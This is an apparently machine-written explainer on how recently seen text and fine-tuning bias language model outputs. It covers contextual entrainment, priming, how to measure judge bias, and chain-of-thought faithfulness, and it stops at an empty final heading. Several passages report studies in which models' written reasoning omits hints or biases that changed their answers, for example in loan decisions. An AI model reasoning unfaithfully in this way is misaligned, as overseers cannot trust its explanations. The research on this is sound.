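# How recently seen text biases later language model outputs

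## What it means for recent text to bias a language model

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Chatbots and coding assistants use these probabilities to build their answers one small piece at a time. The probabilities depend on what the model learned in training and on the text it has just received. That text can shift them even when it is irrelevant to the question.

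After the words "Greece is located on the continent of", Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available model from Meta, ranks "Europe" first, with high probability. *Llama See, Llama Do* (Niu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested two additions before this text, neither of which contains any information about Greece. Adding the single word "Asia" raised the probability of "Asia", but "Europe" still ranked first. Adding the sentence "Iraq is located on the continent of Asia" instead made the model incorrectly rank "Asia" first.

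### From text to probabilities

Before a model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Llama-3.1-8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. A common word is usually one token, but a rarer word may take several. The first token of "Abuja", the capital of Nigeria, is "Abu", so Niu and colleagues tracked the probability of "Abu" when they tested whether the model could name the city.

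For each token in the vocabulary the model computes a raw score, the logit. Logits can be any number, positive or negative, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to one. It raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $p_i$ its probability. Suppose a vocabulary had only three tokens, and suppose some earlier text raised the logit of "Asia" by 1.5 while leaving the other two alone. (The numbers are invented for the illustration.)

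| Token | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 5.0 | 0.87 | 5.0 | 0.62 |
| Asia | 3.0 | 0.12 | 4.5 | 0.37 |
| Africa | 1.0 | 0.02 | 1.0 | 0.01 |

"Europe" loses a quarter of the total probability even though its logit has not changed, because the probabilities must sum to 1. It is still the most likely answer. If the logit for "Asia" had risen by 2.5 instead of 1.5, "Asia" would have been ahead, at 0.62 against 0.38. Whether a given rise changes the top answer therefore depends on how close the logits were to begin with. The effect on unlikely tokens is easy to miss. A rise of 1.5 takes a token from a probability of 0.0001 to about 0.00045, which is more than four times as high, but the token still almost never appears in an answer.

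Once it has the probabilities, the system either picks the most likely token or samples one according to those probabilities. It adds that token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Each new token depends on the context, which consists of the instructions, documents, user messages, and the model's own output so far in the current session. The model's first sentence is therefore part of the recent text that influences its second.

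In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, attention heads let earlier text affect the next token. The model holds a long list of numbers for each position in the text and updates these lists layer by layer. At each position, an attention head scores the earlier positions for their relevance to the current one, then copies over a blend of their information, with more from the positions that scored higher. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, 1,024 in all. The other main components of a layer work on one position at a time, so if the word "Asia" early in a prompt changes the token that follows "the continent of", its influence has passed through attention heads.

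What each head selects and copies depends on the model's weights, which are numbers set during training. This model has roughly eight billion of them. Training adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability the model gives to the token that came next in an existing text. Pre-training, the first and longest round, uses a very large and varied collection of text. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a smaller set, which changes the weights again. Developers have long used these two steps. For example, *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (Li, 2022) describes BERT, an early transformer, as pre-trained on general prediction tasks and then fine-tuned for particular uses.

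### Two routes from recent text to an output

Recent text can be in the model's context, where attention heads carry its influence forward. It can also be text the model was recently fine-tuned on, in which case it has changed the weights and doesn't need to be in the context when someone asks the question.

Text in the context stops influencing the model when the session ends. If a user leaves the conversation about Iraq and asks about Greece in a new context that contains only the instructions and the question, the model gives the original probabilities again. Some products save notes from one session and insert them into the next, but this only puts the text back into the context without changing the weights.

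Influence through the weights affects every later session and every user until somebody retrains the model or returns to an earlier copy. It is also harder to trace. A person who sees an odd answer can search the conversation for a stray "Asia", but text from fine-tuning does not appear there.

### Why models respond to recent text at all

A language model that ignored recent text would predict poorly, because words tend to repeat within a document. An article that mentions hostages once will probably mention them again, even though the word is rare in English overall. *Empirical Estimates of Adaptation* (Church, 2000) measured this tendency by splitting each document in several years of Associated Press news into two halves and counting how often a word from the first half appeared in the second. In the 1990 articles, "hostages" appeared in the second half of about 1.5% of all documents,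 but in 56% of those that had used it in the first half and 0.7% of those that had not.

If mentions of a word were independent, a name with probability *p* of appearing in a document would appear twice with a probability of about *p*². For "Noriega", the Panamanian leader then in the news, *p* was about 0.006, so *p*² would be 0.000036. Church found that the probability of two mentions was about 0.75*p*, or 0.0045, more than a hundred times higher. The increase depended much more on a word's meaning than on its frequency. "Kennedy" and "except" were about equally common in the 1990 articles, but when "Kennedy" appeared in the first half of an article, its chance of appearing in the second half rose from 1.2% to 27%. For "except", the chance rose only from 1.6% to 4.9%.

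Engineers had made use of this regularity more than a decade earlier. Speech recognisers have to choose between words that sound alike, and the language models of the 1980s helped them by estimating the next word from the two words before it, using counts from a fixed collection of text. Kuhn, in *Speech Recognition and the Frequency of Recently Used Words* (1988), added a cache, a store of the last 200 words of each part of speech, and averaged its estimate with the fixed model's. Kuhn and de Mori (1990), in *A cache-based natural language model for speech recognition*, developed the idea and tested it on samples of British English. In its simplest form the combination is

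$$P(w) = \lambda\,P_{\text{cache}}(w) + (1-\lambda)\,P_{\text{fixed}}(w)$$

where λ is the share of trust that goes to the cache. Take a word with a fixed probability of 0.0001 that has occurred twice in the last 200 words, so that its cache probability is 0.01. With λ at 0.1 the combined probability is 0.00109, about eleven times the fixed one.

Language modellers usually score a prediction by its surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next. Lower is better. If the recent word does come back, its surprisal falls from 9.2 to 6.8 (in natural logarithms). If a word from outside the cache comes instead, its surprisal rises by only about 0.1, because it has lost just a tenth of its probability. With these made-up numbers, the cache lowers average surprisal if more than about one word in 24 is a repeat of this kind. Real text easily exceeds that rate.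 Kuhn found that the next noun was already among the last 200 nouns 25.8% of the time.

His early results also show that the cache can be given too much weight. With 20% of the weight on the cache, the model gave the nouns that actually occurred 2.3 times as much probability on average as the fixed model did. With 90%, it did worse than the fixed model by a factor of 1.5. According to *Analyzing and Improving Statistical Language Models for Speech Recognition*, a 1994 thesis, later work settled on values of λ between 0.07 and 0.28. In one isolated-word recogniser, the cache cut errors by 5% on short documents and by 24% on long ones. Long documents benefit more because the cache starts each document empty and needs some text before it becomes useful.

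By 2017 researchers were also attaching caches to neural networks, as *Learning to Create and Reuse Words in Open-Vocabulary Neural Language Modeling* (2017) reports. Transformers don't need a separate cache, because their attention heads can draw on any earlier word in the context and can pick up much more than word counts. Niu and colleagues credit a 2020 paper by Brown and colleagues with naming this ability in-context learning, in which a model infers the type of task from the prompt with no change to its weights. When Niu and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on correcting misspelled words, the right answer was among the model's three most likely tokens 73.6% of the time after one worked example and 99.0% after five.

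The pull of the word "Asia" probably has the same origin. Pre-training favors weights that raise the probability of recent words, because those words recur in most documents. But a prompt can join texts that no writer would have put in one document, and raising the probability of recent words then doesn't improve prediction. This explanation is an inference from the statistics of documents. Niu and colleagues measured the effect in finished models but did not trace it back through training, and they consider how models use information from prompts not yet fully understood.

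### When influence counts as bias

Recent text biases a language model when it influences the output in a way that the task gives no reason for. An influence counts as bias if someone who understood the task would not want the earlier text to make that difference. This definition is narrower than the everyday sense of prejudice, and it doesn't depend on how large the influence is or which part of the model produces it.

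Whether a text's influence on a model counts as bias can depend solely on the question that follows. Suppose a model reads the false sentence "The capital city of Germany is Moscow" and is then asked for the capital of Germany. It might reasonably answer "Moscow", since the user may be writing fiction or setting a logic puzzle. Researchers call such cases knowledge conflicts, because the context contradicts what the model learned in training. If the question is instead about the capital of Nigeria, there is no conflict, and the sentence should not affect the answer. When Niu and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B the sentence followed by the Nigeria question, the correct answer stayed first, but "Berlin" and "Moscow" rose to second and fourth place among the possible answers, which is bias because the sentence was irrelevant to the question.

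Recent text can also help and harm at the same time. Given only "In Argentina, people speak the language of", the same model ranked "love" and "football" high, which fit the phrase as a figure of speech. After the researchers added "In Russia, the primary language is Russian" in front, "Spanish" came first. A careful reader would also take the added sentence as a sign that the name of a language should follow, even though it contains no facts about Argentina. Across all questions of this type, a sentence about another country raised the average probability of the correct language from 0.23 to 0.56. It also raised the average probability of the other country's language from 0.008 to 0.011, which nothing in the task justifies, but the help far outweighed the harm. The sentence about Iraq had the same form and showed that the name of a continent should follow, but its pull towards the wrong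 continent outweighed that help.

This makes "ignore irrelevant text" a poor rule for fixing the problem. A text is usually considered relevant if it contains the answer. The sentence about Russia doesn't, so the rule would have removed it, and the model would have gone back to "love" and "football".

### The word "priming"

Researchers often call the effect of earlier text on later output priming, a term from psychology, and call the earlier text the prime. In the classic experiments, people see a string of letters and decide as fast as they can whether it is a word. They recognise "nurse" sooner after "doctor" than after "airplane", according to *On the psychology of environmental preferences* (2024), and one explanation is that concepts form a network in memory and activity spreads between neighbouring concepts. Recognition was about 85 milliseconds faster in a 1973 experiment by Schvaneveldt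 and Meyer, according to the online textbook page *priming effects*.

Accounts differ on who introduced the term *priming*. *Contrasting the primings between English and Chinese* traces it to papers that Quillian published in the 1960s on how people retrieve meanings from memory, while *Politicians lie, so do I* credits Meyer and Schvaneveldt. Psychologists have since extended the term to effects that vary widely in reliability. *Two Failures to Replicate High-Performance-Goal Priming Effects* reports that psychologists have replicated the word-recognition result many times, but its own two experiments failed to reproduce a claimed effect of primes on people's goals.

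Like language models, people can be influenced by their own recent output. *Word association task responses prime associations in subsequent trials* (2024) found that a person's answer to one cue made a related answer to the next cue more likely. The effect was no longer statistically significant when one unrelated cue came in between.

None of this is evidence about language models. A model has no human-like reaction time, and attention heads that copy information between positions need not resemble anything in human memory. Niu and colleagues add the same caution about their term "contextual entrainment", which also has a namesake in psychology. They use it to describe a pattern in the outputs, without making a claim about cognition. For a language model, priming just means that a prime changed the later output compared with a baseline. The baseline is the output for the same question without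 the prime, or with neutral text in its place. The prime can be a sentence in the context or a text from fine-tuning.

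## Measuring the bias without asking the model

A model judge is a language model that scores, grades or approves items. It may reject a piece of code because the code is poor or because it has just rejected ten other pieces, and the answer looks the same in both cases. Records of past sessions can't distinguish the two causes, because a run of rejections may just mean that the batch was weak. An experimenter can distinguish them by giving the same model the same item twice and changing only the earlier text.

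Call the item *x*, the earlier text *c* and a possible answer *y*. The experimenter compares the probability of the answer with the earlier text in the context, p(y | x, c), and its probability in a fresh context that holds only the instructions and the item, p(y | x). The simplest measure is the difference:

$$\Delta = p(y \mid x, c) - p(y \mid x)$$

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied this design to long sessions in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*. They asked a model a question, had it debate or read for a while, and then asked again. If a question has more than two possible answers, an experimenter can find the share of probability that moved between answers by adding up the absolute changes in probability and halving the total. That share is about 0.26 in the invented table of Europe, Asia and Africa above.

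When the suspected influence is fine-tuning, the experimenter gives one prompt to two copies of the model, from before and after the training.

### Four ways to take a reading

The usual way to estimate these probabilities is to send the same prompt many times and count the answers. This requires no access to a model's weights, so it works on commercial models that keep them secret. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) took 30 responses per prompt to investigate odd behavior in several models. In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, misstated the range of results from a short function that takes two numbers named "max" and "min". It claimed that the inputs 10 and 2 give values from 2 to 9, when they give values from 2 to 11. After the researchers renamed the numbers "a" and "b" without changing the arithmetic, the error appeared in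 1 of 30 responses.

Sampling misses small effects on unlikely answers. The rise from 0.0001 to 0.00045 described earlier would take a token from one appearance in 10,000 responses to one in about 2,200, and few experiments collect enough responses to detect that. Sampling also requires converting free text into verdicts. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested whether a model's earlier yes/no verdicts affect its later ones, but the software could not extract a verdict from 7% of the responses. The overall effect was 0.17 standard deviations, but it would have been only 0.025 if all the unreadable responses had gone against it.

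Measuring token log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model computes for each token, avoids the sampling noise. A single run gives the exact probability of the next token, even for very unlikely tokens. The experimenter needs either the model's weights or a provider that reveals the log-probabilities. They also have to decide which tokens count as the same answer, since "No", "no" and "Not" are all different tokens. The method works poorly when the model writes a long passage of reasoning first, because the probability of the final "no" then depends on which reasoning the model wrote, and the experimenter has to average over many samples.

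A third option is to record what the model does. Geng and colleagues gave models a task and a set of tools, such as booking systems for different restaurants, where each choice implied an opinion. This takes more preparation than asking a question, and they needed another model to judge which opinion a choice implied. After ten rounds of debate about moral and safety questions, GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases and its action in 40.6%, while Claude Sonnet 4 changed its stated position in 24.9% and its action in 40.0%. An experimenter interested in actions therefore has to measure them directly. The experimenter also needs to compare either percentage with how often the model changes its answer between two fresh contexts, because sampling alone will flip some answers.

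An experimenter with access to a model's weights can look inside the model. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a property, such as an upcoming "no", from the list of numbers the model holds for each position. The logit lens converts the numbers at an intermediate layer into token scores as if that layer were the last. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, told models that a Stanford professor favored a certain answer. In written reasoning that never mentioned this hint, the logit lens ranked related words among the top five tokens at some positions in intermediate layers.

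This shows that information about the hint was present, but not that it affected the answer. To test for an effect, Karvonen and colleagues gave a predictor model a transcript and a proposed edit to the prompt, and asked whether the edit would change the behavior. The predictor did no better with the help of three tools that describe a model's internal numbers than with the transcript alone. The tools' descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behavior, but almost never linked them. One tool explicitly stated a causal link in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit changed the behavior.

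Switching off a component and running the model again gives causal evidence of the component's role. Niu and colleagues used this method on attention heads to study how recently seen words bias the output. However, the same component may also do useful work that the experimenter hasn't tested.

### Controls

A history of ten rejections differs from a fresh context in other ways too. It is longer, contains earlier questions and answers, and covers particular items in a particular order. Any of these could change the next verdict, so experimenters add comparison texts that share some of these features but not the others.

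| Comparison text | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| None, in a fresh context | The model would have given this answer anyway |
| Irrelevant text of equal length | Any long text has this effect |
| A balanced history, half "yes" and half "no" | Any run of earlier verdicts has this effect |
| The opposite prime, such as a history of approvals | Any history pushes the answer in this direction |
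| The same history in shuffled order | The effect comes from one particular order |
| The same history with its errors corrected | The effect comes from the length or subject of the task, not from the errors |

The balanced history matters because it can itself shift verdicts. In Temkit's experiment, judges saw each item in a fresh context, after a history with 90% of one verdict, after a history with 90% of the other, and after an equal split. Even the balanced histories moved judges towards "no", so a comparison with the fresh context alone would overstate the effect of earlier rejections and understate the effect of earlier approvals.

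*A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2025) measured how accurately models answered questions about images with no examples in the prompt, with unbiased examples, and with examples slanted towards one answer. For many of the models, the accuracy gap was already large with unbiased examples, and slanted examples did not significantly widen it. Without the unbiased examples for comparison, the gap would have looked like an effect of the slant.

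Irrelevant text is hard to choose because any word may act as a prime, so using several different filler texts is safer than using one. Geng and colleagues tried a related check, keeping a long text but removing the parts that bore on the question. After reading conservative books, Grok 4 changed its position on political questions in 90.0% of cases. When they blanked out the most relevant sentences, between 10 and 200 of them, the figure was still between 83.3% and 90.0%. This suggests that the shift didn't depend on the sentences about the topic. However, the test used only ten questions, and the software chose sentences by similarity of meaning, so it may have left persuasive ones in place.

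Corrected histories are most useful on long tasks, where the number of mistakes and the length of the history grow together. If performance falls after a history full of mistakes but doesn't fall after an equally long one without them, length alone can't have caused the drop.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A judge sees one borderline item ten times in each of three conditions. It answers "no" 4 times in a fresh context, 7 times after a history of rejections and 6 times after a balanced history.

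The raw shift is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. A second measure uses odds, the probability of "no" divided by the probability of "yes". The history of rejections raises the odds from 0.67 to 2.33, a factor of 3.5, and the change in log-odds is

$$\ln\frac{0.7}{0.3} - \ln\frac{0.4}{0.6} = 0.847 - (-0.405) \approx 1.25$$

If the judge chooses between just two tokens, the log-odds equal the logit of "no" minus the logit of "yes", so the history has moved the gap between the logits by 1.25. The same shift on an item that the judge almost always accepts would raise the probability of "no" only from 0.01 to about 0.034. The raw shift in probability is better for estimating how many verdicts will change, and the shift in log-odds is better for comparing items with different baselines.

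Only 0.1 of the 0.3 increase is due to the slant of the history, because the balanced history already raises the probability of "no" to 0.6 and the slanted history raises it to 0.7. The other 0.2 must come from something both histories have and the fresh context lacks, such as their length or the presence of earlier verdicts. Without the balanced history, an experimenter would have attributed the whole 0.3 to the slant, three times its actual effect.

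All of this assumes that the proportions are accurate, and with ten samples they are not. The standard error of a proportion, its typical distance from the true value, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error here is about 0.15 for each condition and about 0.21 for the difference between two conditions. A 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors either way, so it runs from −0.12 to 0.72 for the raw shift and from −0.32 to 0.52 for the effect of the slant. The formula is only approximate for samples this small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.1, the experimenter would need about 350 samples per condition.

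Taking all of them from the same item would not be enough. They would give an accurate figure for this item, which might have an unusual wording that makes it easy to sway, and say little about borderline items in general. The same goes for the history if every run uses the same one. Responses to one item resemble each other more than responses to different items do, so each additional response adds less information than a new item would. A standard correction estimates how many independent readings the data are worth:

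$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here *n* is the total number of readings, *m* is the number per item, and ρ is the share of the variation that comes from differences between items. Temkit had 8,387 scores from 63 items, about 133 per item, with a ρ of 0.066. The formula gives an effective sample size of about 870 independent scores. Even a small ρ greatly reduces the effective sample size when each item is scored this many times.

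### What the stated reasoning leaves out

A judge cannot reliably report whether its earlier rejections affected the latest one, though asking it would take much less work than measuring the effect. It has not evaluated the item in a fresh context, so it has no second verdict to compare. Its reply also depends on the same context as the verdict, so whatever biased the verdict can bias the explanation. A model's explanations can also vary between runs on identical input, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out.

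Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. To test whether this reasoning reveals an influence, researchers plant a hint in the prompt, find the cases where it changes the answer, and check whether the reasoning mentions it. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues planted hints such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that these hints systematically changed the models' answers but did not appear in their reasoning.

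In a larger test at Anthropic in 2025, Chen and colleagues added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young later tried the same six types on 12 models with downloadable weights and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%, so the low figures from 2025 don't apply to every model. The rates also depend on how acknowledgment is classified. Three methods of classifying Young's 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

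Planted hints only test influences that a researcher has already thought of. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search for others. They had seven models screen job candidates, approve loans and admit students. The influences were in the applications rather than in an earlier conversation, but the comparison works the same way.

A language model read 30 applications for each task, without seeing any decisions, and suggested attributes that might matter. For each attribute, a model then rewrote the applications in two versions, one that emphasized the attribute and one that removed it. A check for accidental differences between the versions eliminated 42% of the candidate attributes. The model under test then decided on both versions of each application, and the researchers counted the decisions that differed between versions.

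The model saw each version only once, so some decisions flipped by chance. Chance flips should be equally common in both directions, so the researchers used McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes/no data, to check whether one direction was more common than chance would explain. They made the threshold stricter to account for the number of attributes they tried. They also dropped any attribute that the model cited as a reason in more than 30% of the flipped cases. The remaining attributes changed the model's decisions, but the model mostly didn't mention them.

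One of these was religion in Claude Sonnet 4's loan decisions. The two versions of each application differed only in a sentence about religious affiliation, and applicants from minority religions were approved 3.7 percentage points more often across 2,500 applications. The model's reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the pairs where the decision changed. In one pair, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as fatal in one version and acceptable in the other. Most of the effects in hiring were between 3 and 5 percentage points. For example, QwQ-32B favored Spanish speakers for a software job whose description mentioned no languages.

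To check the method, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to favor certain attributes, either secretly or openly. The method found 85% of the secret biases and correctly excluded all the open ones. However, it can only find attributes that have been suggested for testing, and the model that judged whether reasoning cited an attribute agreed with human readers in only 84 of 100 sampled cases. Models also differed widely in how often they mentioned an attribute. One related to race appeared in 6% of GPT-4.1's ordinary responses and 67.5% of Grok 4.1 Fast's, though some of Grok's mentions were dismissals, such as a note that an applicant's background was irrelevant to the loan.

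### When stated reasoning is informative

Zaman and Srivastava object that reasoning can leave out a hint and still show how the model reached its answer. They split the effect of a hint into two parts. Let $x$ be the question and $x_h$ the question with the hint, let $r$ be the reasoning the model wrote without the hint and $r_h$ the reasoning it wrote with it, and let $p$ be the probability of the hinted answer. Averaged over questions, the parts are

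$$\text{direct} = p(x_h, r) - p(x, r) \qquad \text{indirect} = p(x, r_h) - p(x, r)$$

Measuring the direct part means adding the hint while keeping the reasoning fixed. Measuring the indirect part means leaving out the hint but inserting the reasoning it produced. With the hint about the professor, the indirect part was reliably different from zero for all three small models and all three sets of questions, even though the reasoning never mentioned the professor. So the reasoning carried some of the hint's influence. A reader could see the arguments that led to the answer but could not tell that the hint had prompted them.

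Zaman and Srivastava also found that a model can, by chance, omit a hint from one response and mention it in another. When they sampled 16 responses from one small Gemma model, the chance that at least one mentioned the professor was close to 90%. It stayed below 50% for the two other models, and taking more samples made little difference when the hint was in a line of metadata. These rates are rough, because only 36% of the mentions their judge model reported were real, and the judge found only 31% of all real mentions. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) accepts that tests with hints can overstate the problem, but argues that any notable amount of unfaithful reasoning remains dangerous.

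The best evidence in favor of explanations comes from using them to make predictions. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 models make decisions and explain them, for example about whether a patient had heart disease. Other models then predicted the decision for a slightly different patient, with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

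$$\text{gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

where *A* is the accuracy of the predictions. The explanations helped for every model, with gains from 11% to 37%. The subject made a large difference, with an average gain of 42.8% on diabetes cases but only 6.0% on moral dilemmas. Between 5% and 15% of explanations misled every predictor. In one dilemma GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men rather than swerve into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. These results concern facts in the case itself, though, and an explanation that covers those facts well may still leave out the effect of the previous ten cases.

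A model's written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model can't solve the task without it, according to research summarized in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), while on other tasks a model may keep writing long after it has settled on an answer. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found that models tended to be less certain of an answer when it depended on reasoning steps whose content did not support it. This makes bias harder to detect from the reasoning, because stray text can most easily change an answer when the model is uncertain.

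*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) directly tested how text in the context affects answers. The researchers gave 15 models questions along with information about the user's preferences, such as a political leaning. The information was either a plain summary or raw material such as emails, and it appeared either in the user's message or in a tool result. They counted only cases where the model had taken no firm position without the information. They measured how often an answer followed the preference (*F*), and how often the reasoning behind such an answer recorded a decision to do so (*V*). The answer followed the preference without a recorded decision in a share *F*(1 − *V*) of the counted cases.

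In all 15 models, the reasoning recorded the decision less often for raw material than for summaries, and less often for tool results than for user messages. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap between user messages and tool results ranged from 0.08 for GLM 5.2 to 0.77 for one OLMo model. An assistant that works through files and search results therefore gets much of its context in the form its reasoning is least likely to record. Instructing the models to name their sources reduced the gap in unrecorded influence for seven of them. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed that gap by at most 0.07.

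## Words in the context become more likely

A language model usually gives a token a higher logit once that token has appeared in the context, even when the token has nothing to do with the question. Niu and colleagues named this effect contextual entrainment. They measured it by comparing a model's logits for the same question with and without a short text in front of it. They tested five openly available models, GPT-2 XL and four Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters.

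### The experiment

The questions came from LRE, a public collection of more than 10,000 facts. Each fact has a source, a target and a relation, such as Canada, Ottawa and "capital". Niu and colleagues selected 15 of the 47 relations and left out those that were too obscure for some of the models, such as the arch-enemies of superheroes. Templates turn a fact into an unfinished text like "What color are mangoes on the inside? They are", which the model should continue with "orange". One of four types of context then goes in front:

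| Context | Example | Relation to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Related | On the inside, bananas are white. | A true fact of the same kind about something else |
| Irrelevant | The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | A true fact of a different kind |
| Random | Promotion | One word drawn from a large collection of American English |
| Counterfactual | On the inside, bananas are green. | The related fact with a false target |

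For each prompt, the researchers recorded the correct token ("orange") and the token the context introduced ("white", "Ottawa", "Promotion" or "green"). They tested up to 100,000 combinations per relation.

The random word matters most for explaining the effect. A sentence about white bananas makes "white" a somewhat more reasonable prediction, since it shows that a color should follow and that the inside of a fruit can be white. "Promotion" isn't a plausible color for a mango, so if its probability also rises, a word doesn't have to be relevant to become more likely.

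The token's probability rose in all five models, as did the probabilities of tokens from the other types of context. Most of these tokens started with probabilities between about 0.00001 and 0.001, and the context could multiply them by 10 to 100.

### Why a large rise can leave the answer unchanged

These are the averages for Llama-3.1-8B across all relations. The last column is the logit of the correct token minus the logit of the context token, so the context token has the higher logit only when this difference is negative.

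| Context | Probability of the context token | Factor | Probability of the correct token | Logit gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related | 0.0048 → 0.03 | about 6 | 0.39 → 0.47 | 7.8 → 4.5 |
| Irrelevant | 0.00008 → 0.0025 | about 30 | 0.38 → 0.35 | 13.6 → 7.5 |
| Random | 0.0003 → 0.0035 | about 10 | 0.38 → 0.34 | 13.5 → 8.3 |

The random word became ten times as likely, but the correct token was still nearly a hundred times as likely as the random word. A system that samples its answers would produce the random word about once in 280 answers instead of once in 2,900. A system that always picks the most likely token would usually give the same answer as before.

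Related contexts caused the smallest relative rise in probability but the largest absolute rise, about 0.02. They also left the smallest gap, because their tokens were already plausible answers. Ranking the contexts by relative rise alone would therefore put the most dangerous one last.

The averages don't show that on some prompts, the correct and wrong answers were close enough in probability for the context to change the model's answer. For example, a sentence about an Asian country made the model place Greece in Asia. Questions about a landmark's continent are especially susceptible to this effect because there are few continents to choose from. On these questions, a related context lowered the average probability of the correct continent from 0.36 to 0.28 and raised that of the wrong one from 0.009 to 0.07.

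The table also shows that after a random word, the correct token's probability fell by nearly 0.05, but the random word's probability rose by only 0.003. Most of the lost probability went to tokens that had not appeared in the context, so competition from the random word can't explain the drop.

### When a distracting context helps

On average, related contexts raised the probability of the correct token, even though they never contained the answer. The probability rose most for the languages of countries, from 0.23 to 0.56, and nearly as much for currencies, from 0.19 to 0.51. It rose only from 0.83 to 0.91 for well-known capitals, and it fell slightly for constellations, from 0.28 to 0.26.

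For prompts like the one about the language of Argentina, sentences that had nothing to do with languages helped just as much as related ones, while a random word lowered the probability of the correct language from 0.22 to 0.18. So although the sentence about Russian seemed to help by showing what kind of word should come next, any plain factual statement may have the same effect, perhaps because it makes a figure of speech such as "the language of love" less likely to follow.

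For the other relations, however, irrelevant sentences mostly lowered the probability of the correct token. An exception was the instruction-tuned Llama, a version that Meta trained further to follow users' requests, whose average rose from 0.27 to 0.34 after irrelevant sentences.

### False statements

When the question was about Greece, "Japan is in Africa" in the context raised the logit of "Africa" more than "Japan is in Asia" raised the logit of "Asia". Niu and colleagues consistently found that false statements had this larger effect, and warned that it could make models vulnerable to misinformation. They didn't test why it happens. One possibility is that a text with an obvious falsehood is more likely to be fiction, a puzzle or unreliable, so facts learned in training become a worse guide to its next word. The false tokens also ended up with higher logits than the true ones, so a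 lower starting point can't fully explain their larger increase.

A different kind of false statement gives a different result. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, told models that "The capital of Germany is Munich" and then asked for the capital of Germany, so the statement directly contradicted the answer. They tested seven Cerebras-GPT models, which share a design and differ in size. The figures are the average rise in the logit of the context token:

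| Context | 111 million parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 9.69 | 2.30 |
| Related | 7.06 | 3.90 |
| Irrelevant | 3.02 | 4.61 |
| Random | 0.82 | 1.97 |

False statements had the strongest effect in the smallest models, but in models with at least 1.3 billion parameters they had less effect than related true ones. The researchers fitted a power law, $E = aN^b$, where $E$ is the rise in the logit and $N$ is the number of parameters. The exponent $b$ was −0.33 for false statements and 0.22 for random words, so a tenfold increase in parameters cuts the effect of a false statement by about half and raises the effect of a random word by about two thirds. Pythia, a second family of models, showed both trends.

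Kukreja and colleagues suggest that larger models get better both at copying patterns and at filtering out claims that conflict with what they have learned. A random word makes no claim, so there is nothing to filter. They didn't examine the models' components to check this. About a third of the decline for false statements arises simply because the false answers already had higher logits without any context in the largest model (6.19) than in the smallest (3.65), which left less room for a rise.

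The two findings on false statements are compatible. A model that has learned the capital of Germany can use that fact to counter the claim about Munich, but having learned that Japan is in Asia doesn't directly help it avoid stating that Greece is in Africa. Neither study tested models larger than 13 billion parameters, so the trends may not continue in today's largest models.

### Finding the attention heads responsible

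Niu and colleagues next looked for the attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B that carry the effect. Testing the 1,024 heads one at a time would miss heads that only matter in combination, and there are far too many combinations to try them all. They used differentiable masking, which searches for a whole set at once:

1. Attach a switch to every head. A switch set to 1 leaves the head's output alone, and a switch set to 0 replaces it with zero.
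2. Give each switch an adjustable number that determines how likely it is to be on. An on/off switch can't be adjusted gradually, so the method adds random noise to the number and converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. It rounds this value when it runs the model but uses the unrounded value to work out which way to adjust the number.
3. Run the model on questions with a distracting context and compute a loss, a score that the search tries to make as small as possible.
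4. Adjust the numbers slightly to lower the loss, and repeat for up to 500 passes through the training questions. The model's own weights never change.
5. Test the chosen set on questions that the search didn't use.

In outline, the loss is

$$(\ell_{\text{context}} - \ell_{\text{correct}}) + \lambda \times (\text{share of heads switched off})$$

where ℓ is a logit and λ sets the cost of switching off more heads. The first part rewards a larger gap in favor of the correct token. The second keeps the set small.

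The search selected 36 heads for questions about capitals, which is 3.5% of the total. Across the 15 relations, the number ranged from 30 to 110, or roughly 3% to 10%. These counts are approximate, since five repeat searches on capitals returned 60 to 96 heads. Any two of the repeat searches shared only 32% to 55% of the heads that either had selected, though this is far above the 3% to 5% expected by chance. Niu and colleagues suggest that other heads can take over when some are off, so several different sets may work.

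### What happens without these heads

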